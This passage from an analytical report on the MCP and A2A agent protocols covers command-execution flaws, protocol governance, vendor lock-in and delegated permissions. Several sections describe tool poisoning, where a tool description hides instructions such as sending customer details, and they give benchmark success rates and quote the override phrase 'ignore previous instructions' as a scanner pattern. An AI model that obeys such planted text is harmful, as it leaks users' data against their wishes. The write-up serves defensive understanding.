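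That is harmless if only the computer's owner can change the configuration. OX Security found many products in which others could change it too. Some web applications let visitors enter the configuration through a form. In some coding editors, text that the model read could lead it to change the configuration, and in one of them, Windsurf, this required no action from the user. The researchers also submitted a test entry to 11 directories of MCP servers, and nine accepted it. They ran commands on six live platforms and reported problems to more than 30 projects and companies.

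OX Security's announcement lists ten vulnerabilities by CVE number and marks three as patched, six as reported and one as having a warning. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* says that the makers patched more than ten. The list doesn't show that many, but some makers may have issued patches later or without a CVE number.

### Where the 200,000 comes from

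The announcement gives about 7,000 publicly accessible servers and "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances", without explaining either count. According to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, a VentureBeat article from May 2026, the researchers found the 7,000 by scanning for public Internet addresses with stdio active and extrapolated the larger number. They therefore assumed roughly 28 further instances for each one they found, and they have not published their reasoning for this ratio.

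Even the smaller number is hard to interpret. A stdio server runs as a local process and can't be reached over the Internet, which is why Padilla left such servers out. The 7,000 are presumably web-facing applications that start local servers. A scan for stdio wouldn't show whether outsiders can change a given application's configuration, because that depends on how its developer built it. The 7,000 is best read as a count of places where the flaw might matter, and the 200,000 as a guess at how many more there are. The ten listed vulnerabilities and the six live platforms are much better evidence that the problem is real.

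### Anthropic's answer

OX Security asked Anthropic to change the design, and Anthropic declined. According to OX Security, Anthropic called the behavior "expected" and said that the design is a secure default and that checking input is the developer's responsibility. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic later changed its security guidance to recommend using such connections "with caution".

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that a malicious server can do anything on the computer "by virtue of being run", so the kit can't protect the user from it afterwards. The stdio transport "is not a sandbox", meaning it doesn't restrict what the program can reach, so anyone who wants to isolate a local server has to arrange that separately.

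flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* collects similar answers from other companies. LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, said that application authors must check input from untrusted sources. The developers of FastMCP, a popular kit for building servers, said that stdio starts a program by design. The makers of the coding editor Cursor pointed out that a user has to accept any change to the configuration file. The report takes this agreement as a sign that nobody had thought hard about the threat.

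ARMO, another security company, defends the design. Since about 2015, Jupyter, the notebook software that most data scientists use, has run programs named in configuration files, and nobody calls that a critical vulnerability. Some code editors run a command from a project's settings when a developer opens the project folder, with less warning than MCP clients give.

### Specification, kit or product

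OX Security is inconsistent about where the fault lies. It blames the protocol's architecture in its announcement, but in the subtitle of its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* it traces the exploits to "one root cause in Anthropic's MCP SDK". The distinction matters because the SDKs could add a check without changing the messages that clients and servers exchange.

The specification contributed little to the problem. Any local transport has to start a program, and a command that starts a useful tool looks much like one that starts a harmful program. The immediate mistake was in the products that let strangers write to the configuration. Developers can avoid this mistake, since GitHub's product withstood OX Security's tests.

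But when so many separate teams make the same mistake, the kit they all used probably made that mistake easy. OX Security proposed that the kits run only commands from an approved list, or make developers explicitly switch on a "dangerous mode" to run anything else. An approved list can be bypassed, since the agent framework Upsonic already had one and one of the ten vulnerabilities is a way around it. The explicit switch seems better, because it would take a developer one line of code and would warn the many who had never considered that a stranger might reach the configuration.

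The maintainers had already dealt with the related danger of links that install a local server with one click. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), a proposal that is now final, requires a client to show the user the exact command, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for approval. This helps people installing a tool on their own laptop if they can judge the command, but not a company whose web application starts programs on its own machines. It also doesn't apply to servers already installed.

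### Tool descriptions that a model may obey

A model receives tool descriptions in the same stream of text as the user's request and the developer's instructions, and it cannot reliably tell which of these to follow. Attacks that hide instructions in text a model reads are called prompt injection. When the instructions are in a tool's description, the attack is called tool poisoning.

Suppose the bookkeeping assistant also has access to a currency converter made by a stranger. The converter's description could include an instruction to send customer details along with each amount. The model may comply, and the user may never see the description. The attack can work even if the model never uses the converter, because the instruction can affect how the model uses the accounting tool. A server can also show an innocent description when the user approves it and change the description later.

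Two benchmarks from August 2025 tested this in the laboratory. *MCPTox* (2025) added poisoned descriptions to tools from 45 real MCP servers and gave them to a range of agents. The attacks succeeded over 72 percent of the time against the most vulnerable agent, and no agent refused more than 3 percent of the time. Safety training mostly teaches models to refuse requests that look harmful, but the instruction in a poisoned description can be an ordinary one, such as to read a file. *MCPSecBench* (2025) offered three AI applications a malicious tool whose description closely matched the user's request, and the attack worked every time. This shows that models choose tools by how well the description fits, a slightly different weakness from obeying hidden orders. Companies have since replaced many of the models available then, so the percentages may not hold for current products.

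Poisoned descriptions on real servers seem to be much less common than successful attacks in the laboratory. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that analyzed the code of 1,899 open-source servers and found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5 percent. Padilla flagged 47 of 414 live servers, or 11 percent, using software that looks for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and checks whether a server changes its tools' definitions without telling the client. The real figure could be higher or lower, because an attacker who avoids known phrases could escape the first check and a careless update could trigger the second.

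The specification, the kits and the products can only partly address this weakness, because it lies in the models. The protocol makes it easier to exploit, since it needs free text from strangers to work with tools that nobody has seen before. MCP's specification tells clients to treat descriptions of a tool's behavior as untrusted unless they trust the server. A client can't fully follow that advice while still giving the text to the model. Its developer can choose to have it show the user any change to a description, or deny tools by unknown makers access to private data.

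According to Model Context Protocol, the maintainers are discussing proposed labels for how trustworthy or sensitive a tool and its data are. Software could enforce these labels without relying on the model's judgment. But a dishonest server would label itself trustworthy, so the labels would have to come from the client or from someone who has checked the server.

### Signed agent cards

A2A's agent cards also contain text that another company's model may read, including descriptions of the agent's skills. The first version of A2A gave clients no way to check who had written a card, so someone who altered a copy in a directory could change the agent's address and receive tasks meant for that agent.

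Since version 0.3, released in July 2025, publishers have been able to sign the card. The publisher's software puts the card into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or order don't matter, then signs it with a private key. The client puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed an address or a skill since the card was signed.

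A signature helps most when a card reaches the client through a directory. If the client fetches the card directly from the agent's own website, HTTPS already protects the card in transit. The client also needs to know which key to trust. If it accepts any key that comes with the card, an impostor can sign a false card with their own key.

A valid signature shows who published the card and is responsible for its text. It doesn't show that the agent is honest or competent, or make the text safe for a model to read.

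A2A makes signing agent cards optional for publishers and only recommends that clients check the signatures, so each side has reason to wait for the other, as with USB-C authentication. But Lane's count shows that few companies publish cards yet, so requiring signatures would cause much less disruption than a similar change to MCP. Zhou and colleagues point out that it is still unclear whether A2A's logins have the same flaws as MCP's.

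### How far deployed servers have moved

The official software kits have changed fastest. All four top-rated kits supported the July 2026 revision the day it was released, and together they are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol. New products can therefore get the stricter authorization rules with little effort. An existing server gets them only when its owner installs the new kit, and even then it may not require a login.

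The Model Context Protocol roadmap (2026), updated on November 16, acknowledges that existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens". An API key pasted into a settings file often gives full access until someone cancels it. The protocol's maintainers plan to finish a method that ties a token to the program it was issued to, so that a thief can't use it elsewhere. They also want agents to have their own identities, because the current rules assume that a person with a browser is present to approve access.

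The roadmap also includes redesigning the local transport so that local and remote servers use the same message format. The redesign wouldn't settle the dispute with OX Security, because the application would still start the local server as a program on the same computer.

Old MCP servers may at least disappear faster than old Wi-Fi routers did. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 were gone three days later. Some may only have been offline temporarily, but many seem to be short-lived experiments on shared hosting services. With such high turnover, the security of MCP servers a year from now will depend more on how developers set up new servers than on whether owners repair old ones. A developer who puts a server online over a weekend will probably keep the kit's default settings, and the specification still allows kits to leave authorization off.

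## Whether an open specification prevents lock-in

Anyone can read the MCP and A2A specifications and build products from them without paying a fee. A2A Protocol presents A2A's neutral governance as a reason to build systems of agents "without platform lock-in". But a company that doesn't depend on the firm that invented a protocol can still be unable to leave the platform its agents run on.

Suppliers of earlier technologies kept control by licensing a part that every accessory needed, charging for patents, adding proprietary features to an open protocol, or cutting their service off from other companies' services. Only the first method depended on a closed design, and companies used the other three with published standards.

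### The chip in the Lightning plug

Apple introduced the Lightning connector with the iPhone 5 in September 2012. The plug had 8 contacts instead of the previous connector's 30, and it worked either way up. It also contained a chip. TechInsights' *Apple Lightning Cable Teardown* describes the chip's circuits as consistent with serial communication and some simple security features.

A company that wanted to make Lightning accessories joined Apple's licensing program, MFi ("Made for iPhone/iPod/iPad"), and ordered the connectors from Apple. According to 9to5Mac, the connectors had serial numbers for each accessory maker and contained authentication chips. 9to5Mac also relayed a warning that Apple could disable unauthorized accessories with a software update. In 2013, iPhones began to warn users who plugged in an uncertified cable.

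Apple controlled the timing too. A month after the launch, the MacRumors article *Apple's Lightning Cable Contains TI Chip 'Likely' to Have Security Features* (2012) reported that accessory makers were still waiting for Apple to give them instructions and certify their factories. Apple briefed them that November.

Some manufacturers cracked the authentication chip in Apple's Lightning cables and sold cheap unlicensed ones. The accessories users already owned probably did more than the chip to keep them on iPhones. Someone with $200 worth of Lightning docks, cables and speakers had to replace them or buy adapters after switching to another brand of phone. Apple kept the port on new iPhones until the EU's charger law was about to rule it out.

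The program also protected users. Licensed cables had to pass Apple's tests, and the phone could display a warning about unlicensed ones. People who bought USB-C cables with the wrong resistor got no such warning.

### FireWire's fee and CSIRO's patent

FireWire, a connection for cameras and disk drives, became a published IEEE standard in 1995. It carried up to 400 megabits per second, compared with 12 for USB at the time. Apple had led its development and held important patents, and in early 1999 it asked manufacturers for $1 per port. A company selling 10 million computers with two ports each would have owed $20 million.

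Intel had planned to build FireWire into its PC chips but instead backed a faster version of USB, which manufacturers could use without paying a royalty. Within months, Apple and the other patent owners pooled their FireWire patents and cut the royalty to 25 cents per finished product, but Intel didn't return to FireWire. FireWire was also at a disadvantage because it needed more expensive chips than USB.

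Manufacturers could avoid Apple's fee because they hadn't yet committed to FireWire. The Australian science agency CSIRO claimed royalties on Wi-Fi after manufacturers had already committed to it. CSIRO had applied for a US patent in 1993 on a way to send fast radio signals indoors, where echoes off the walls blur them. The IEEE's 802.11a standard of 1999 used the method, as did several later versions of Wi-Fi. CSIRO had promised the IEEE that it would license the patent on reasonable terms for 802.11a, but the promise didn't specify a price or cover the later versions.

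By the time CSIRO went to court in 2005, manufacturers couldn't drop the method without making their products incompatible with existing networks. Fourteen companies settled in 2009 for about A$205 million, and a second group settled in 2012 for about A$220 million.

CSIRO's patent made Wi-Fi more expensive but didn't tie buyers to one supplier, because all manufacturers faced the same claim. A patent owner that also sold agents would be a bigger danger, since it could charge its rivals a fee that it didn't pay itself.

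### Microsoft's addition to Kerberos

Kerberos lets people log in once and then prove who they are to other computers on the network with an encrypted ticket. MIT developed it, and the IETF published version 5 in 1993. Each ticket has a field for authorization data, which the IETF left for others to define.

In Windows 2000, Microsoft used a field in Kerberos login tickets to list the groups a user belonged to. Suppose Anna works in accounting and logs in through a free Kerberos server running on Unix. Her ticket proves who she is but lacks Microsoft's list, so a Windows file server can't tell from the ticket that she may open the accounting folder. A company that wanted this to work smoothly had to run Microsoft's login server too. Microsoft could argue that it had followed the standard, because the field was meant for such additions.

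In April 2000, after complaints, Microsoft published the format in a file that readers could open only by agreeing to treat the contents as a trade secret. They could review the format but not build products with it. Users of the technology site Slashdot posted the text in May. Microsoft demanded that the site remove it, but Slashdot refused.

The European Commission ordered Microsoft in 2004 to give competitors the information they needed to make their products work with Windows servers. Microsoft lost its appeal in 2007 and published its documentation freely the next year. Samba, an open-source project, released a full replacement for Microsoft's login server in December 2012, almost 13 years after Windows 2000 went on sale.

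### Google Talk leaves the network

Google launched its chat service, Google Talk, in 2005. It used XMPP, an IETF standard that lets people on different chat services exchange messages, much as email does. In January 2006 Google connected Google Talk to other XMPP servers, so a Gmail user could chat with someone whose university ran its own server.

In May 2013 Google introduced a replacement, Hangouts, which didn't connect to other companies' servers. People who moved to Hangouts could no longer chat with friends who used those servers. Google had some reason to dislike the old arrangement. Spammers had abused the connection, and Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, complained that Microsoft had linked its service to Google's users without offering the same in return.

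When Google disconnected, the harm fell mostly on the smaller services. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people use the large service and everyone's contacts are spread evenly across all 1,000. When the large service disconnects, its users lose about 10 percent of their contacts, while users of the small services lose about 90 percent. Many small-service users will then join the large service. XMPP remained open, and anyone can still set up a server, but Google was still free to disconnect.

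### Tesla publishes its plug

Tesla did the reverse with its charging connector. It introduced the plug on the Model S in 2012 and for a decade used it only for its own cars in North America. Most other makers there used a bulkier plug called CCS. In November 2022 Tesla published the design of its plug and invited others to use it. Ford and General Motors agreed to switch in the spring of 2023, and most other large carmakers followed. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published the first version of the design as J3400 in December 2023.

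Tesla had good commercial reasons. It could sell electricity to drivers of other cars, and the US government was offering $5 billion for highway chargers, provided they served cars with CCS ports. Tesla also had a strong bargaining position because, by its own count, its network had 60 percent more charging posts than all the CCS networks combined.

Letting other companies use Tesla's plug did not by itself give their cars access to Tesla's charging network. Ford drivers gained access to most of Tesla's fast chargers only in early 2024, after the two companies had made an agreement and connected their systems, and drivers of some other makes waited much longer. But any company could build charging stations with the same plug, so Tesla's hold on drivers could weaken as rivals built more of them.

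### Who could charge for MCP and A2A

The licenses of Model Context Protocol and A2A rule out most of what Apple did with Lightning and FireWire. Model Context Protocol's governance rules put new code and specification text under the Apache 2.0 license and let contributors keep their copyright. A2A uses the same license, which allows anyone to copy, change and sell the work. Contributors also give users a free license to any of their patents that their contribution necessarily infringes. A company that sues over patents in the work loses the patent licenses it received from others.

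This protection has gaps. The patent promise binds only contributors, so an outside company could still assert a patent, as happened with Wi-Fi. The license was also written mainly for software. Its patent terms cover "the Work", and a lawyer could argue that a product written from scratch using only the specification is a different work. The Linux Foundation offers another license for specifications that explicitly deals with such products. And Anthropic first released MCP under the MIT license, which doesn't mention patents.

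Neither protocol contains anything like Apple's chip, so a toolmaker doesn't need a key from Anthropic or Google. But the license doesn't stop the maker of an AI application from blocking every tool it hasn't approved.

### Who has the votes

The two projects divide control differently. The A2A column below is based on the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, which describes the rules as of March 2026, before A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation.

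| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds seats | Individuals, with none reserved for a company | Eight companies, each of which appoints one employee |
| Who has the final say | Two Lead Maintainers, who can veto any decision | A majority of the committee members present, if at least half attend |
| How long seats last | For life, in the case of Lead Maintainers | Until the committee adopts a permanent arrangement, due 18 months after the project began |
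| Who can change the rules | Only Lead Maintainers can propose a change; two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the project's legal entity must approve it | The committee decides how to choose its members |

MCP's founders gave seats to individuals partly to prevent "capture by any single organization", according to Model Context Protocol. Yet both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work at Anthropic. In April, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced Delimarsky's promotion and the appointment of Clare Liguori of Amazon as a Core Maintainer. The other five Core Maintainers include Nick Cooper of OpenAI and Paul Carleton of Anthropic.

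These six Core Maintainers can't call a vote to abolish the veto, even if they all want to. They can only block changes that the Lead Maintainers propose. The Lead Maintainers are also Core Maintainers, so if they vote too, they need votes from four of the other six to reach two-thirds.

This doesn't show that Anthropic runs MCP for its own benefit. The Lead Maintainers are supposed to explain their reasons publicly, and they would keep their positions if they left the company. If they abused the veto, other companies could copy the specification and continue it under another name. But those companies would have to persuade thousands of toolmakers to follow them, so they probably wouldn't do it over a minor abuse.

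Google has one of the eight votes on A2A, and the others belong to Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. If four members attend a meeting, three votes are enough for a decision. The group is harder for one company to control, but all eight sell software or cloud services to businesses, and neither their customers nor small developers have a seat. The committee's 18 months end in December 2026, so it may soon change.

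*AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) describes the Agentic AI Foundation's Technical Committee, which reviews proposals for new projects. The committee has one representative from each of the eight Platinum members, the foundation's highest-paying tier. Paying for Platinum membership therefore gives a company a say in which protocols the foundation takes in, but does not make it one of MCP's maintainers.

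### How companies can add features

Both projects expect companies to add their own features, and both make these additions easy to recognize. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* requires a company to start an extension's name with a web domain it owns, as in com.example/refunds. Only official extensions may use the project's prefix. The client and server each list the extensions they support, and software development kits leave extensions off until a developer turns them on.

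An MCP extension can't become official and stable until it has a conformance scenario and has worked between a client and a server from independent developers. Microsoft's addition to Kerberos would have failed the second requirement in 2000, because Microsoft didn't allow anyone else to build the other half. The A2A Project's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance* is less strict, requiring one production-quality implementation, some evidence of interest, and a committee vote.

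These rules apply only to extensions that seek official status. Google's *A2A Extensions* presents it as an advantage that anyone can define and publish an extension. A company could therefore publish an extension's name and keep its details secret or license them on any terms.

An optional extension can also become compulsory in practice. An MCP server may reject clients that lack an extension it needs. The documentation for AP2, Google's payment protocol, recommends that merchants' agents mark the AP2 extension as required. If they do, a shopper's agent without it can't pay. This is reasonable for payments, and AP2 is open to all. But if a popular shopping site required a private extension, agents from other companies couldn't buy there even if they followed A2A perfectly.

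Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP extensions* (2026) acknowledges that some applications have built proprietary features on MCP, such as systems for displaying interfaces. The maintainers promise to help the developers of these features move to extensions, and they have had one major success. OpenAI had built its own kit for showing interactive pages in ChatGPT. According to Nalley, OpenAI and Anthropic then combined it with a community project to create MCP Apps, which ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code all support. A toolmaker can now write one interface for all four.

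### Who runs the directories

A client that already knows an agent's web domain can fetch its A2A card without a directory, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. Directories matter when a user asks for something new, such as a service that prints photos.

MCP has an official registry, backed by Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and the MCP directory PulseMCP. Its maintainers include people from Anthropic, PulseMCP and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, according to an undated list in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry*. They can remove entries for reasons such as spam, malicious code or impersonation (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

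The official registry has limited power over which servers users see. It stores information about servers but does not rank them. Model Context Protocol advises AI applications not to read the registry directly but to use marketplaces, which copy its entries and decide what to show. A server in the official registry can therefore be invisible to users of a marketplace that leaves it out.

Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), the proposal from Microsoft, Google and others, works like a search engine. Toolmakers publish descriptions of what they offer, discovery services index them, and an AI application describes a task and gets a list of matches. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* states, "Whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set." Microsoft considers this a benefit, because a company can limit its agents to approved tools. It also expects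 many discovery services, and the design lets one service combine its results with those of others.

Some of the companies that wrote the specification also run such services. GitHub's agent finder searches GitHub's own catalog or a customer's private one, and Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* promotes Google's Agent Registry, part of its platform for businesses. Users could choose among these services, but most will probably keep the one their assistant came with.

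Web search suggests that an open specification may not prevent lock-in. Anyone can publish a web page or build a search engine, yet a US judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely by paying to be the default search engine. Google spent $26.3 billion on such payments in 2021. Similarly, an AI assistant could follow every open protocol and still look for a photo printer through its maker's discovery service, which could list the maker's partners first.

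### Who could disconnect

Neither MCP nor A2A obliges a company to keep accepting outsiders. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant, Celia, and other companies' apps. Tencent is connecting its messaging app, WeChat, to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers so people can use those assistants to start chats and calls.

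The foundation's neutral governance covers only the text of A2A. If Tencent decided that WeChat should work only with its own assistant, the foundation couldn't stop it. As with Google Talk, the harm would be uneven, because WeChat's users could still open the app by hand, while other assistants would lose access to the service their users most want to reach.

### Memory, payment and habits

Morabito and Tatipamula argue that the makers of connected devices deliberately kept their products incompatible as a business model. If open protocols make it harder to keep agents incompatible, companies have an incentive to look for other ways to retain customers. Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Agentic AI Foundation, told Axios that companies want "the whole stack to be open", but much of it currently isn't.

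Memory is probably the most important part of lock-in. After a year, a bookkeeping assistant may have learned which suppliers accept late payment, how the owner likes reports laid out, and which customers dispute every bill. None of this moves when the owner connects a new assistant to the same tools. In *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems*, Sharma, de Vos and colleagues (2025) found that only two of the eight agent protocols and related projects they compared handled this kind of stored information, and neither was MCP or A2A. Some companies in Nvidia's new consortium may prefer to leave it that way, since the group considers it reasonable for memories to stay inside one platform.

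Memories are often plain text, so a user can ask the old assistant to write them out, then paste them into the new one. This may work well for a list of preferences but less well for thousands of past decisions. EU data protection law gives people a right to a usable copy of data they have provided, but regulators' guidance excludes from this right what a company has inferred from that data, which may be the most useful part of an agent's memory.

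Payment could similarly lock users in. The Linux Foundation reports that more than 60 organizations support AP2 and that Google's shopping protocol is compatible with it. If someone's assistant holds their saved cards, spending limits and return records, and their favorite shops accept only that assistant's shopping protocol, they have a strong reason to keep using it. Shops can make switching easier by supporting both of the main protocols.

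Lock-in is hardest to detect when a model works best with its own maker's tools. Developers also adjust instructions and tool descriptions until one model behaves well, and another model may misread them. Small differences in accuracy add up over a long job. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 99 percent of the time, it completes about 90 percent of jobs without a mistake (0.99¹⁰). At 97 percent per step, it completes about 74 percent. A customer who sees this drop after trying a competing model might conclude that the model is worse, when it may only need different instructions.

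### Whether temporary control pays for better designs

The best defense of proprietary control is that companies invest more in a design if they can keep the benefits for a while. Apple's Lightning connector fits this argument. In 2012 the standard phone plug was micro-USB, which went in only one way. Apple designed a better plug that worked either way up, and put it on its new phones without first getting competitors to agree. USB-C, which also works either way up, didn't appear until 2014.

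But Apple made most of its money from phones, not accessories, so it would probably have designed a good connector even without licensing. Once customers owned Lightning accessories, Apple also had less reason to improve the port. The iPhone 14, released in 2022, still transferred data over its cable at up to 480 megabits per second, the same as the iPhone 5, while Apple's laptops had much faster USB-C ports.

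Tesla is better evidence, because charging stations are expensive and few companies would build thousands of them for their competitors' customers. Tesla's early network helped it sell cars, which paid for more stations. But Tesla also built a large network in Europe, where the Model 3 has used the common European version of CCS since its launch there in 2019. For the first few years, Tesla kept other cars out with software. So exclusive use of the stations may have encouraged the investment, but an exclusive plug wasn't necessary.

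In both cases the company opened up under outside pressure, from a law in one and from subsidies and a rival plug in the other. A period of control seems easiest to defend when customers can expect it to end.

The argument has little force for MCP, which Anthropic gave away from the first day. It has more force for memory and discovery, which cost money to develop and which a company might neglect if a competitor could copy the results at once. Letting users take their data elsewhere wouldn't remove the incentive to develop these features, because a company could hand over a user's memories and still keep its method of organizing them secret.

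### Whether a user can leave

Counting the companies that support a protocol doesn't show whether customers can switch. A direct test would be to move a working agent from one vendor to another and record what is lost. For the bookkeeping assistant, the test could cover the following:

| What has to move | An easy move | A sign of lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The new assistant connects to the same MCP servers | Some servers require the old vendor's private extension or accept only its client |
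| Permissions | The owner imports a list of past approvals and confirms it | The owner has to reconstruct every approval and limit from memory |
| Memory | The old vendor exports it in a documented format | The export is missing or leaves out what the agent learned |
| Payments | The same shops and banks accept the new assistant | The owner loses suppliers or has to open new accounts |
| Quality | The new assistant does the same 100 jobs about as well after a few days of adjustment | Results stay worse even though the new model performs well elsewhere |

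When an owner switches assistants, the old assistant's access tokens shouldn't move to the new one, because a thief could use any token that the owner can move. The owner can safely move a record of their decisions about permissions, for example that the assistant may read invoices, may pay up to $500 and may not delete anything. The new assistant would then get its own tokens for the same tasks.

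Sharma and colleagues warn that switching costs rise sharply when each agent needs its own interface, data format and login method. MCP has reduced the need for separate interfaces to tools. How much data formats and login methods matter is still largely a guess. Researchers could ask a few dozen small firms to switch agents, then count the hours each firm spent and how many gave up. That would provide better evidence than any list of a specification's supporters.

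The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers switch providers and export their data, normally within 30 days after a notice period of at most two months. It probably covers many agents that run on a vendor's servers. But a vendor can comply by handing over a large file of records, and the law can't ensure that a competitor's agent will be able to use it.

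## Which safety requirements a protocol can carry

A customer who switches assistants can take along a rule such as "pay up to $500 and delete nothing". The rule protects them only if other companies' systems can read and act on it. So for each safety requirement, it makes sense to ask whether a program can express it as a message, whether the recipient can check it, and whether anyone can enforce it.

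Suppose Lena asks her assistant to book a hotel room in Lyon on May 14 for under 200 euros. The assistant sends a request to a travel agency's agent, which sends one to a hotel's agent. Lena has an account with the company that provides her assistant and possibly with the agency, but the hotel has no record of her.

### Who is asking

The agency first needs to know whose program is contacting it. An IETF group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is writing standards for how running software proves its identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies the group's work to agents. Each agent gets one identifier and a short-lived credential that matches a private key. The assistant signs its request with the key, and the agency refuses the request if the signature fails its check. The paper advises against using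 ordinary API keys for this because anyone who copies one can use it.

Identity therefore passes all three tests, but it settles less than people tend to expect. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software is making a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. "Which software" is also ambiguous, since it could mean an assistant that a million people may run, Lena's copy of it, or a helper program that her copy starts for ten seconds to compare prices. The hotel may not need to identify any of these, as long as it can tell that someone with the authority to book will pay.

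### Permissions that shrink at each hop

Lena's assistant can also read her calendar and email. If it forwarded its own access token, the agency and the hotel could use it to read her email, unless the email service noticed that the token came from the wrong program. If the agency used only its own token, her email would be safe, but the hotel couldn't tell whether any customer had authorized the booking. *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026) describes both practices among companies that connect agents to tools, and recommends exchanging the token at each hop.

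Token exchange, part of the OAuth family, has been an IETF standard since 2020. A program sends the token it holds to a login service and gets back a new one for a particular recipient, usually with fewer permissions. The new token can name both Lena and the agent acting for her, or only Lena, in which case the recipient sees the request as hers. Trent prefers naming both, because an investigator can then see who acted and on whose authority.

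For Lena's booking, the tokens might look like this:

| Who holds it | Who accepts it | What it permits | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena's assistant | Her calendar and payment services | Read the calendar for May; spend under €200 on one hotel room | 1 day |
| The travel agency's agent | The agency's booking system | Book one chosen offer for May 14 at €187 in total | 15 minutes |
| The agency's agent, when it contacts the hotel | The hotel | Reserve one room for May 14 at €172; cancel that reservation | 5 minutes to book; until the stay to cancel |

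The agency keeps the 15-euro difference as its fee. Someone who stole the hotel token could at most reserve or cancel one room for one night, and couldn't see Lena's calendar or book a suite.

The hotel's token doesn't include the 200-euro limit, because a hotel that knew the limit could charge 184 euros for the 172-euro room. For the same reason, the assistant should probably ask the agency for offers first, compare them with the limit on its own, and get a token only for the offer it picks.

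Permissions can narrow at each hop even when the recipient has rights that the sender lacks. According to the minutes of the IETF's July meeting, Justin Richer remarked that limiting permissions as they cross a boundary often means expanding rights within a limited scope. The agency, for example, may have a contract that gives it discounted rates and late cancellation, which Lena could never get herself. The part of her authority that others can use should still shrink at each hop.

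Limiting each token also doesn't limit the total. If the assistant malfunctions and books rooms at three hotels for 187 euros each, every booking is within the limit, but together they cost 561 euros. None of the hotels can detect the extra bookings. Only a party that sees every payment, such as Lena's payment service, can stop the second one, so that party must also receive the "one room" rule.

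The agency's own computers are another weak point, since a booking may pass through a dozen small programs there. Someone who finds a token in a log file could reuse it with a higher price. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the agency swap each incoming token for a transaction token, which works only for one transaction with fixed details, so a request that changed 172 euros to 1,720 would fail.

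All this assumes that the login services of three companies accept one another's statements. In an IETF draft on "identity chaining", the assistant's login service signs a grant addressed to the agency's login service, which checks it and issues its own token. The companies have to set up that trust beforehand. When engineers proposed IETF work on auditing agents, Sweeney, who works as an engineer at cred.ninja, asked what happens to such a chain if one hop uses cookies or an API key. If the hotel's old reservation system accepts only the agency's API key, the hotel learns nothing about Lena or her limits, and the agency has to apply those limits on its own.

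### An approval that others can check

Lena may want to approve the booking before it becomes final. If she does this by pressing a button in the assistant, only the assistant knows that she pressed it, and a hijacked assistant could claim that she did. Kasselman and colleagues therefore count a confirmation inside the app as authorization only once her login service has turned it into a signed grant, for example after sending a notification to her phone. They note that the existing standard for such notifications doesn't fit well when approval is needed in the middle of a task.

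European banks already work this way for online payments. Since September 2019, EU rules have required the approval code for most of these payments to be specific to the amount and the recipient, so changing either invalidates it. The same design would let the agency check that Lena approved 187 euros for this hotel on May 14. If the price rose to 195 euros, which is still under her limit, the agency would need a new approval. But nobody can check that she read the notification before tapping "approve".

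Companies also have to agree on which actions need approval. *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, the version 0.1 draft of the Personal Agent Protocol from Meta and Sierra, uses a hotel to show how requirements can vary by action. Any agent may search for rooms, an agent whose user has signed in may see reservations, and booking requires the user's approval. But the protocol's basic permissions are only "read" and "write", so a company would need something more detailed to express a price limit.

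The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP), an open proposal, defines a separate message format for human decisions. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Notation for the Human-Agent Symphony*, CHAP's core has seven methods, which let participants read a workspace's rules, join, leave, create a task, update it, complete it and read the log. In an example, Alice gives a support ticket to an agent, which drafts a reply. She overrides the draft, and the log records her exact change and her reason, "Too apologetic for a routine update".

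That is more informative than most approval logs, which record only a yes or a no. However, approving, rejecting and overriding belong to an optional profile, as do pausing a workspace, rolling it back and signatures. CHAP's designers kept the core small so that every implementation can be tested against all of it, which is a sensible reason given OSI's experience with options. As a result, two products can both follow CHAP's core and still be unable to exchange an approval or a stop.

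### When Lena cancels midway

A minute after approving the booking, Lena learns that her meeting has moved to Paris, and she tells the assistant to stop. The result depends on how far the request has traveled:

- If the agency hasn't contacted the hotel yet, it drops the task and reports it as canceled.
- If the hotel has the request but hasn't answered, the agency has to pass the cancellation on. Until the hotel replies, the assistant can honestly tell Lena only that it doesn't know whether she has a room.
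- If the hotel has confirmed, stopping the task achieves nothing. The agency has to cancel the reservation itself, and the hotel may charge for that.

A2A has a message for canceling a task, and a remote agent that can't cancel must return an error. This works between two agents, but the agency decides whether to then contact the hotel, and the hotel's task has a different identifier that the assistant may never have seen. The proponents of agentproto had this gap in mind when they gave the example of canceling a hotel but keeping the flight.

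The assistant can check the reply to a cancellation but can't force one. It can protect Lena better by leaving the step that commits her to pay until last. A hotel could hold the room for free for ten minutes and book it only after a separate confirmation. If anything goes wrong before then, including a lost cancellation message, the hold expires and she owes nothing.

### Taking permission back

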